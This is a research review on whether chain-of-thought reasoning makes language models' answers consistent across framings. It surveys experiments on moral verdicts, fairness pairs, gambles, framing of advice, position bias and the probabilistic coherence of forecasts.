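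A model can also explain a conflict away. In the Ajay River case, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that "south of" means little across continents. If so, "No" is a reasonable answer to both questions, and comparing the two answers would not reveal a mistake. To find one, the model would have to notice that it had understood "south of" differently the first time.

### Settling it on the evidence

Once its reasoning has exposed a conflict between two beliefs, a model has to settle on one. Whichever it wrote first may have an advantage, since everything it writes afterwards builds on it. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled while reasoning. On one set of questions, 71.1% of the runs that recalled only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of the runs that recalled at least one false fact. On another set, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%.

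Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared runs of the same question, and the gap shrank but didn't disappear. The remaining gap doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since something else in a run might have caused both. But it is what we would expect if models build on their early mistakes instead of correcting them.

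A defender of the argument can reply that reinforcement learning rewards a model for abandoning a wrong first answer, as long as the trainers can check the final one. This reply is strongest for mathematics and code, and weaker for forecasts and matters of opinion, where there may be no correct answer to reward. A model without search tools also can't gather new evidence, as Lewis could by looking out of the train. It can only recall more of what it has learned, and if a falsehood is common in its training text, that may bring up more support for the falsehood.

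### Reaching the same result next time

When a model reconciles two beliefs in one conversation, the result does not carry over to the next, because the model's weights have not changed. Andreas observes that a language model starts a text without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs. The next conversation therefore begins with the same two dispositions and no record that an earlier instance found them to conflict.

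The result could still carry over if the model repeated the same work in every run. A person doesn't need to remember whether 391 is prime if they can reliably work it out again. Carry-over in this sense depends on how reliable the other three steps are, and the model will give the old answer whenever a question's framing doesn't bring up the conflict.

Developers could instead train the model on the settled answer, but this might not change its answer under every framing. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used training methods that hide parts of a fact, so that a model has to predict each name in the fact from the other. This greatly reduced the reversal curse. On facts about invented celebrities, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy in the reversed direction rose from near zero to 45%. But the model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained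 far apart. Given the difference between two representations, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether they belonged to a fact and its reverse or to two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had stored the two directions separately, though they can't rule out a more complicated link between them. If they are right, the two directions agreed because training had taught the model both, and changing one later might leave the other unchanged.

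### How four likely steps become an unlikely result

The argument needs every step to succeed, so the chances multiply. The following numbers are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the ones before it did:

| Step | Invented chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Detection | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Decision | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Carry-over | 0.9 | 0.25 |

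Each step succeeds at least half the time, but reconciliation requires all four and succeeds only about 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252). Improving retrieval, the weakest step, helps most. Raising its success rate from 50% to 90% would raise the overall rate to 45%, while perfect carry-over would raise it only to 28%.

Longer reasoning may also help one step and harm another, because it gives the model more chances to bring up the other answer but also more room to argue for the first one. If it raised retrieval from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowered decision from 0.7 to 0.5, the overall chance would still be 0.252.

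### Agreeing without noticing a conflict

A model's answers may still agree more than a quarter of the time, because it can reach the same answer from each framing without noticing a conflict in any run (convergence without detection). If Gemini 2.5 Flash had compared hemispheres on both questions, it would have got both right without considering its other answer. Reasoning can produce this agreement by letting the model work out the answer from scratch or just by making the right fact easier to recall, as it did for GPT-5 on reversed questions.

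Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% it reached with real reasoning. The repeated phrase contains no comparison of beliefs, but it gives the network more computation before it answers. More accurate answers are usually more consistent, so a larger reasoning budget could raise consistency even if the content of the trace had no effect.

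Reconciliation and convergence can easily look the same in a consistency score. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a model contradicts itself on 100 pairs of questions and reconciliation resolves 25 of them. If the model reaches matching answers by convergence on 40% of the other 75, that adds 30 more. An experimenter would find that longer reasoning had resolved 55 of the 100 conflicts, and could easily credit all 55 to reconciliation when it had resolved only 25.

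Reading the traces is one way to tell the routes apart. If reconciliation is happening, some traces should include a mention of the conflict, such as a remark that the answer can't be No to both a question and its reverse. A "wait" followed by a corrected calculation isn't enough, since a model can catch a slip without comparing two beliefs. Finding no mention of a conflict was stronger evidence against reconciliation when models could do little reasoning without writing it out. A model that can connect four or five facts without writing them down might also notice a contradiction that way and write only its final answer.

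The other test uses questions whose answers the model can't compute afresh. An experimenter could train a model on biographies that give an invented woman's birthplace as Lima and on questions and answers that give it as Oslo, much as others have implanted false facts. If longer reasoning raises agreement on geography and arithmetic but not on invented facts like this one, the model was probably working out each answer separately.

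Agreement on the invented birthplace would be better evidence of reconciliation, but the model might give the same answer in both framings just because one of the two facts is easier to recall. The experimenter could check by adding a reason to trust one source, such as a notice that the biographies contain errors, and then, for other invented people, a notice that the questions and answers do. A model that settles conflicts on the evidence should give the birthplace from whichever source the notice doesn't question. If it keeps giving the birthplace that is easier to recall, its answers agree but it hasn't reconciled the two beliefs.

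## Answers to differently framed questions, with and without reasoning

The simplest test of whether reasoning makes a model's answers agree is to ask the same question in two framings, first with reasoning turned off and then with it on, and count how often the answers conflict each time. This test doesn't require invented facts. Researchers have tried it, or something close to it, with moral dilemmas, predictions about people, gambles and business decisions. Reasoning made the answers agree more in some of these experiments and less in others.

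### Moral verdicts

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios. Each model answered every scenario three times with reasoning off (or, for Gemini, at its minimum) and three times with it on, using the same weights in both modes. Madur took the majority verdict in each mode.

Thirty of the scenarios were really ten cases in three versions, which described a person differently, for example by nationality, religion or criminal history. Madur counted a triplet as inconsistent if any version got a different yes-or-no verdict from the others. Another twenty scenarios were ten cases in two wordings. The arrows show the change from reasoning off to reasoning on:

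| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Inconsistent triplets (of 10) | Inconsistent wordings (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 3 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Across both tests, the five models were inconsistent on 11 of 100 cases without reasoning and 9 of 100 with it. Madur concludes that reasoning substantially reduces inconsistency between demographic descriptions, but DeepSeek's drop from 0.30 to 0.10 is a difference of two triplets, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 improved by one triplet each. Consistency between wordings got slightly worse with reasoning. Verdicts varied between identical runs on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so a change of one or two cases could easily be noise.

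The amount of reasoning also differed greatly. Claude wrote 33 tokens on average, or a sentence or two, so its unchanged score is almost no evidence about long reasoning. A changed verdict also isn't always a contradiction, because someone's criminal history may be a good reason to judge a case differently.

Reasoning changed a model's stated ethical theory more often than it changed the verdict. The stated theory changed on 9–19% of scenarios and the verdict on 1–9%, depending on the model.

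### Predictions about people

A much larger experiment found that reasoning made answers less consistent. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters: QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a Qwen model. The models read short profiles of real people from public datasets and predicted whether each person earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would default on a credit card. Each profile came in two versions that differed only in the person's sex (or, for reoffending, race). The researchers turned reasoning off by inserting an empty, already closed reasoning section.

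They got usable answers for 41,404 pairs:

| | Answers agree with reasoning | Answers conflict with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers agree without reasoning** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| **Answers conflict without reasoning** | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning resolved 620 of the 688 existing conflicts between answers, or about 90%, but it also created 3,508 new ones. As a result, the share of pairs in conflict rose from 1.7% to 8.6%. New conflicts outnumbered resolved ones for every model on every dataset.

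Even the 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. With reasoning on, 9.9% of the pairs that had conflicted still did, compared with 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed. Whether two answers conflicted beforehand therefore made little difference to whether they conflicted afterwards. This is roughly what we would see if reasoning worked out each answer afresh and paid no attention to the old conflict. (The pooled figures hide some variation. On Qwen3-32B's income predictions, pairs that had conflicted were about four times as likely as the others to conflict with reasoning on.)

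Pan and colleagues also point out that agreeing pairs outnumbered conflicting ones 59 to 1 before reasoning, so if reasoning has even a small chance of changing only one answer in a pair, it will create more conflicts than it resolves.

To see how the conflicts developed, they ran a truncation test. They cut each trace into ten equal parts, gave the model the profile with only the first part of its reasoning, closed the reasoning section, and measured the probability that the model would answer Yes. They then repeated this with the first two parts, the first three, and so on. In pairs where reasoning created a conflict, the average gap between the two probabilities grew from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.84 at the end of the trace, usually because one answer gradually changed while the other stayed the same. In pairs where reasoning resolved a conflict, the gap shrank from 0.14 to 0.02.

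Pan and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies confidence, pushing each answer further in the direction it was already moving. Some of the growth in the gap is guaranteed, because they selected pairs that ended in conflict. The size of the final gap is more informative. An undecided model could have ended with probabilities just above and below a half, but these models assigned high probability to both contradictory answers.

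It's less clear that the new conflicts are due to prejudice. If a model were reasoning from a stereotype, it should usually favour the same group. Of the 3,508 new conflicts, 1,638 had a Yes only for the man or the White person, and 1,870 had a Yes only for the woman or the non-White person. Some combinations of model and dataset did lean one way. In 269 pairs, QwQ-32B predicted that only the non-White version of a defendant would reoffend, and in 82 it predicted that only the White version would. But Qwen3-32B split 174 to 170 on the same task, which looks more like a one-word change altering the reasoning in no consistent direction.

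Pan and colleagues reply that random sampling can't explain the conflicts, because they had the models pick the most probable token every time. That makes a model's answer to an identical prompt repeatable, but a trivial change in the prompt can still lead a long trace to a different answer. Running each version many times with ordinary random sampling would help. If the two versions differed no more than repeated runs of the same version, the difference would be random variation.

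These pairs may not be different framings of the same question. A person's sex is weak evidence about their income, so a model that used it might predict more accurately. The two versions have the same correct answer only if the model should ignore sex, which is a requirement of fairness more than of accuracy.

### Gambles

Reasoning worked best on questions about gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two gambles, such as one with a 70% chance of $100. They changed the order of the gambles, switched gains to losses, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of past results. They ran each version ten times.

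The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost unaffected by the order or by the switch from gains to losses. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were strongly affected by both. The reasoning models' choices had a correlation of at least 0.86 with those of someone who always picks the higher average payoff, while the conversational models' choices had a correlation below 0.5.

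Calculation probably best explains the result, because it can make a model's choices consistent without the model detecting any inconsistency. A 70% chance of $100 is worth $70 on average, whether it is listed first or second, so a model that multiplies the probability by the payoff will make the same choice in both orders.

However, Ge and colleagues compared different models, not the same model with reasoning on and off. They compared some open-weight models with close relatives, and the ones trained for mathematical reasoning were consistently in the first group. That training may have changed the models in other ways besides making them write more. Asking for more working didn't always help either, since the models usually came closer to maximising the average payoff when they had to give a one-sentence explanation than when they had to give a mathematical one.

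The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles. Its loss versions changed the outcomes as well as the wording, since losing $100 is different from winning it. A model was therefore counted as consistent if it switched options when gains became losses, as someone maximising the average payoff would.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with thinking enabled and without it on four axioms of rational choice:

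- Completeness: given any two options, you prefer one of them or are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you still prefer it when each option comes with the same chance of getting C instead.

Each model's score was the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models with thinking enabled scored higher across model families and sizes. Some tasks specified a goal, such as maximising profit, while others specified no goal and tested only whether the model's preferences were coherent.

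When the instructions didn't specify a goal, the thinking models still maximised the expected gain. They in effect applied a rule of their own, and using one rule for every question tends to produce coherent answers. This suggests that answers can be coherent even when the questions have no correct answer. It doesn't show that the rule was a good one, since people can reasonably prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $110.

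Tak and colleagues then tried to use emotion to change models' choices, working mainly with a small model, Qwen3-4B. In one method, they added text to the prompt that told the model to take on a particular emotion. Without this text, the model in thinking mode switched from the safe option to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff rose above that of the safe option. The model almost never gambled when told to be afraid, however good the odds, and it gambled more when told to be angry, even when the average payoff was worse than the safe option. Emotional prompts changed choices more in thinking mode than without it.

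An instruction to act frightened changes what counts as a good response, so a frightened answer and a calm one don't contradict each other, even though the difference looks like a very large framing effect that reasoning made worse. In the paper's illustration of the process, the model reasons that the expected values favour gambling, but then avoids the gamble because the user wants it to show fear. A proper test of emotional framing would use a sad or frightening story without asking the model to feel anything.

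### Chances of success and chances of failure

In the best-known framing experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes were described by how many people would die, most preferred the gamble.

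Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, looked for similar effects in models' advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that it won't. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain at four probabilities.

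The recommendation changed with the framing in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the question mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. In a follow-up with three of the models and more natural wording, different framings disagreed 34% of the time, while repeated runs of the same framing disagreed only 7% of the time, so random variation between runs does not fully explain the difference.

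Some of the change might be sensible, since someone who mentions the chance of failure may be hinting that they are worried about it, and a good adviser could take the hint. But the prompts contained no other sign of worry, and an adviser should not need a hint to notice that a 60% chance of success leaves a 40% chance of failure.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues did not turn reasoning on and off, and they did not report how much the models reasoned. The differences between models don't settle the matter:

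| Model | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Qwen3-VL, which wrote out its reasoning, was the most consistent, and GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, was the least. But GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model either, was slightly more consistent than the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

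The researchers also tried two remedies. The first rewrote the prompt to include both probabilities, which cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. However, the rewriting turned both framings into the same sentence, so the models were answering the same question twice. The remaining disagreement was roughly as much as we would expect from repeated runs.

The second remedy, which is more relevant to reconciliation, kept the framing but told the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice and to ignore whether the question was phrased positively or negatively. The disagreement rate fell by about a third, to 22.8%. This may understate how much the instruction can help, because the required format put the recommendation before the explanation. GPT-4o-mini had no separate place to reason, so it had to give its recommendation before it could write down the other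 probability.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did vary the amount of reasoning. The experiment used 30 business decisions, five for each of six biases that psychologists have found in people, including framing. Seven models answered a neutral version and a biased version of each decision ten times each, on a scale with 7 or 11 options. Kraishan calculated a score by dividing the average shift between the two versions by the length of the scale. The score was positive if the shift was in the direction typical of people.

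The average framing score was −0.34, a shift of more than three points on an 11-point scale. In all seven models, the shift went in the opposite direction from the one seen in people. Kraishan speculates that training on human preferences has pushed the models past neutrality. A model that overcorrects is still inconsistent, because its answer to the same question changes with the framing.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce any of the six biases. Across all six, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than similar models without reasoning, by 0.03, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.07. Within each model, bias did not reliably fall as the number of reasoning tokens rose.

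This is less damning than it sounds, because the models didn't reason for very long. Kraishan requested budgets of up to 8,192 tokens, but at the largest budget Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 620 tokens on average and GPT-5.1 wrote 118. GPT-5.1 wrote almost as many with a budget of 1,024, so its three budgets tested nearly the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model wrote more, but they largely ignored the limits. The experiment is decent evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning don't remove these biases, but it provides little evidence about the effect of thousands.

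Some of the scores may not measure inconsistency either. Kraishan treats the two versions of each decision as equivalent, but also observes that someone who maximised the expected payoff would get the same large reversed score for loss aversion. If so, those models may have been answering two different questions correctly.

These experiments are also hard to interpret because models have read about them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with and without naming the psychological effect being studied. Without the name, the model chose the certain option almost every time in both framings, a difference of 2 percentage points. With the name, it chose the certain option 99.4% of the time when the question was about gains and 37.5% when it was about losses, a difference of 62 points, compared with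 about 50 in people.

Naming the study produced an even larger effect, 79 points, on an invented non-medical scenario, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook result. Bose suggests that it may have learned the general pattern of a framing experiment and answered to match. Adding one sentence that described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others reversed the effect.

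So a framing effect may only show that the model recognizes the type of experiment. That can't fully explain the changed advice about startups and medical treatments, since those prompts never mentioned an experiment. The tiny effect without the name doesn't prove consistent reasoning either, because when a model nearly always picks the certain option, its answers can barely differ between framings. Bose used one scenario of each kind and did not vary the amount of reasoning.

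### The order of the options

The order of the options is also part of the framing. Position bias is a preference for an option because of where it appears in a list, and researchers have measured it both with and without reasoning.

The results differ with the task. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on questions whose answer is in one of several documents. DeepSeek models that reasoned performed more evenly than models that didn't when the right document moved around. On the other hand, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports on four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters choosing between economic options. Zero means no position bias in the following estimates:

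| Model | No chain of thought | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

With chain of thought, the estimate was further from zero in all four models, and in Qwen 3 it changed sign. Chain of thought also generally made the models' choices more predictable, which is consistent with reasoning amplifying their existing leanings. But these models are small, and larger ones trained to reason might do better.

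*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares how the same models choose the best of several answers on two kinds of question: questions about facts and questions about which answer people would prefer. The models tended to favour the last answer, perhaps because the conclusion comes at the end in their training data. But changing the order of the answers affected their judgements much less on the factual questions.

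Comparing long traces with short ones is risky here too, because the order of the options can affect trace length. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original machine-learning research design and a tampered one. Even on items they got right in both orders, several models wrote longer traces and were less confident when the original came second. If position bias were greater in long traces, the harder order might explain both the bias and the length.

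A similar problem can make longer reasoning look helpful. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' values influence their numerical estimates. In most of the models, longer reasoning traces were associated with less bias, and for Claude Opus 4.7 this was true of 8 of the 9 questions. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that was bad by their own values, so the length was partly a response to the estimate. *Value Leakage* therefore warns against treating the correlation as evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias.

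A truncation test like the one by Pan and colleagues avoids some of this, because the experimenter decides where the reasoning stops. But it can't correct for differences that may already exist in the first few sentences between a trace that would have been long and a short one.

### Which answers come to agree

The clearest improvements were on questions where the model could calculate an answer, such as the value of a gamble, or find it in a document. It could do neither for the business decisions, the predictions about strangers, or the startup question. The right advice on the startup depends on how large the gain would be and how much the investor would mind losing $8,000, neither of which is in the prompt.

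Consistency seems to depend on whether the model applies the same method in both framings. A correct answer to work out can lead it to do so, but the thinking models that maximised expected gains also used one method, without being told to. This would also explain why reasoning can make answers less consistent. If the question doesn't determine the method, a longer trace gives the model more opportunities to choose a different one each time, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it compared hemispheres for only one of the questions about the Ajay River.

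The other important factor is how consistent the answers were to begin with. In the models that Pan and colleagues tested, reasoning raised the share of pairs with conflicting answers from 1.7% to 8.6%. For the models giving advice about startups and treatments, which started at 34%, the same 8.6% would have been a great improvement. The same process could therefore look like reconciliation in one experiment and like damage in another. The small changes Madur found fit this pattern, since the most inconsistent model improved most and two models that had been perfectly consistent between wordings got worse.

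These two explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, framing barely affected GPT-5.1's and DeepSeek-R1's choices between gambles but did shift their answers about business decisions. The kind of question may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different framings and measures. The comparisons that switched reasoning on and off in the same model mostly used short reasoning or models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and experimenters can't always turn reasoning off in the newest models.

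A direct test could compare the original startup question with a version that also states how much the investor stands to gain or lose and that they care only about the average return. The experimenter would ask each version in both framings, with several amounts of reasoning and many runs of each combination. If reasoning made answers to the two framings agree only when the prompt gave payoffs to calculate with, that would explain most of the differences between these experiments. If reasoning produced just as much agreement without the payoffs, the experimenter would have to read the traces to find out whether the models had noticed that a 60% chance of success is the same as a 40% chance of failure, or had simply adopted a rule of their own.

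## Agreement between stated probabilities, bets and decisions

A conflict between two probabilities is harder to spot than a conflict between Yes and No. Suppose a model says in one conversation that an event has a 60% chance of happening and in another that it has a 50% chance of not happening. Neither answer looks odd on its own, but the two chances add up to 110%.

### What incoherence costs

Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that a bookmaker can make money from someone whose probabilities don't add up. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability of happening and a 50% probability of not happening. At those prices, it buys one ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and another that pays 1 if it doesn't. The model pays 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, but exactly one ticket will pay out, so it gets back 1.00 and loses 0.10 whatever happens. If its probabilities had added up to 90%, the bookmaker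 would have bought both tickets from the model for 0.90 and collected 1.00.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use almost the same example in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, and explain that a Dutch book exists exactly when someone's stated probabilities break a basic law of probability. As with other kinds of consistency, avoiding a Dutch book doesn't make a forecaster accurate.

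Probabilities should also fit decisions. Take a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. A model that gives the event 60% should expect to gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so it should accept. In general, a bet that gains *r* or loses 1 is worth taking when

*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(*r* + 1)

With *r* = 2 the threshold is 1/3, so a model that states a probability of 60% and then declines the bet seems to be acting on a probability below 1/3. But this conclusion depends on the model's preferences, since a cautious bettor could believe the 60% and still decline. Caution can't explain why two stated probabilities that should add up to 100% are 60% and 50%.

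### How much a forecaster could lose

Real forecasters are never perfectly coherent. A model might give a candidate a 48% chance of winning on one run and 50% on the next, and such a small difference is no reason to reject its forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) therefore measures how incoherent a set of forecasts is by the profit a trader could guarantee from it.

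Their arbitrage metric treats each forecast as a price in a market. A trader who moves a price from *q* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*q*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss. The metric is the largest profit the trader can be sure of. If the model gives *a* to an event and *b* to its negation, this comes to

violation = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

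If a model gives a probability of 0.60 to an event and 0.50 to its negation, the trader moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and earns about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues based their threshold on this case, so forecasts fail a check if the trader's guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more.

The logarithms make the metric stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation also add up to ten points away from 100%, but their violation is 0.057, more than five times as large. That seems right, because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second gives a 1% chance, a difference that would matter to someone buying insurance.

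Paleka and colleagues applied the metric to ten kinds of logical relation between questions, putting each question to the model separately. They tested models of 2024, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. One of these, o1-mini, failed often:

| Check | Failed, prediction-market questions | Failed, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
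| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

Training o1-mini to reason did not make it coherent, although we can't tell from these figures whether it would have done even worse without its reasoning. The first two rows are nearly equal, and giving the same answer to a reworded question requires no skill with negation, so much of the inconsistency may have come from o1-mini giving a somewhat different number each time it was asked.

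More coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. For the last check in the table, the correlation between incoherence and forecasting error was 0.92 on the prediction-market questions. More capable models are probably better at both, so the correlation doesn't prove that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which prompts GPT-4o mini with a question and then some logically related ones. It treats the answers as market prices, computes the coherent set of probabilities that a trader would move them to, and returns the new answer to the original question. A program outside the model therefore measures the conflict between the answers and resolves it by formula. The forecasts became more coherent on the logical relations that the program used, but not reliably on others, and they didn't reliably become more accurate.

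The program doesn't guarantee agreement even on the relation it uses. Suppose the model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. Starting from the original question, the program compares 0.5 with 0.6 and returns about 0.55. Starting from the first paraphrase, it compares 0.6 with 0.7 and returns about 0.65. Because it settles each conflict separately, the two answers are still about ten points apart.

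### One conversation or several

Newer models also contradict themselves across conversations, but much less within one. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and an older model without reasoning, Qwen 2.5 32B, on 30 sets of questions about future events. One question was whether a Spider-Man film would score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A coherent model can't give this a higher probability than a score of 90% or higher.

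When each question was in a separate conversation, a bookmaker could exploit the models' answers more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the related questions were in one conversation, the rate fell sharply for all three models. It fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 sets.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. Of the four steps towards reconciliation, the missing one was retrieval. When shown the earlier answer, even the model that wasn't trained to reason could usually make the next answer consistent with it.

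However, a model can make its answers consistent without resolving the conflict between its estimates. After giving an event a probability of 60%, it can subtract to get 40% for the negation without reconsidering whether 50% would have been a better estimate. An experimenter could test for this by asking the questions in both orders, in separate conversations. If the model gives 60% and 40% when the event comes first, but 50% and 50% when the negation does, then its answers are coherent within each conversation, but it has only matched the second answer to the first.

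### One number behind sixteen answers

Checks like these treat each stated probability as the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder instead treated every answer as a noisy measurement of a hidden degree of belief, *z*, and asked how much of a model's behaviour *z* alone could predict.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

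Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range and in words. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve posed four decisions in three framings each:

| Act if the probability is at least | Bet: gain if right, against a loss of 1 | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
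| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

The three framings in a row have the same threshold, 1/(*r* + 1), for anyone who cares only about average results. If a model screens a patient when told to act at a 33.3% probability of disease, but declines a bet that gains 2 if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise, it shows a framing effect.

For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

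logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β · logit(*z*)

Here *a* = 1 means the model acts, and logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which converts a probability into a number that can take any real value. α and β are fixed for a given model, domain and prompt, while *z* varies from case to case. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −α/β, which gives its threshold in practice. A larger β makes the switch from not acting to acting sharper. With a threshold of 1/3 and β = 4, for example, the model would act 6% of the time at *z* = 0.2 and 94% of the time at *z* = 0.5. With β = 1, it would act 33% and 67% of the time.

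Smolin and Wilder estimated these parameters from some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. When one of the most capable of the nine models answered two cases differently, the prediction ranked the cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference. For the best models, the single stated probability predicted over 90% as well as all the other answers combined.

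Predictable answers can still conflict, however. A model might decline a bet that gains 2 or loses 1 when its stated probability of winning is 60%, but reliably accept it at 80%. Its stated probability then predicts its choices, but declining at 60% still conflicts with that probability, because the bet has a positive expected value whenever the chance of winning is above one third. Smolin and Wilder found roughly this pattern in weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed differently. They add that risk aversion could justify some of this. The framing effects had largely vanished in the strongest models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to acting at the thresholds in its instructions.

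That is some of the best evidence that recent models' answers agree across framings, but it isn't evidence that reasoning made them agree. All 16 prompts included an instruction to give reasoning first, so there was no condition without reasoning for comparison. The models varied in capability, but GPT-5.6 Terra differs from the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, in its size and training as well as in how it reasons, and any of these could have made it more coherent.

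There is also evidence that models become more coherent without training in reasoning. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models trained only to predict text and finds that, when given new evidence, larger and more capable models change their probabilities in a way that is closer to what Bayes' theorem requires.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder ran one experiment on the reasoning itself. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 a case and asked them to reason about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases. From each passage, they then sampled five separate estimates of the event's probability, which gave 750 estimates per model in each domain.

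Probabilities given for the same case were more alike when the answers shared an opening, and the opening typically accounted for about half of the variance. In an invented example, two answers from one opening are 30% and 50%, and two from another are 50% and 70%. The variance of all four answers is 200, and the variance between the two openings' averages, 40% and 60%, is 100.

In a second version, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 openings per case and asked all 16 questions after each. The stated probabilities predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same opening. Predictions across different openings still usually beat chance.

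The weights give every instance of a model similar leanings about a case, and each instance then forms a more definite belief as it reasons. Reasoning may therefore not make a model's answers agree. When a case is framed differently in two conversations, the model reasons about it separately in each, and the answers can move apart if the two lines of reasoning start differently. This also helps explain why Filbry and colleagues found so much less conflict within a conversation, where later answers can draw on the same text.

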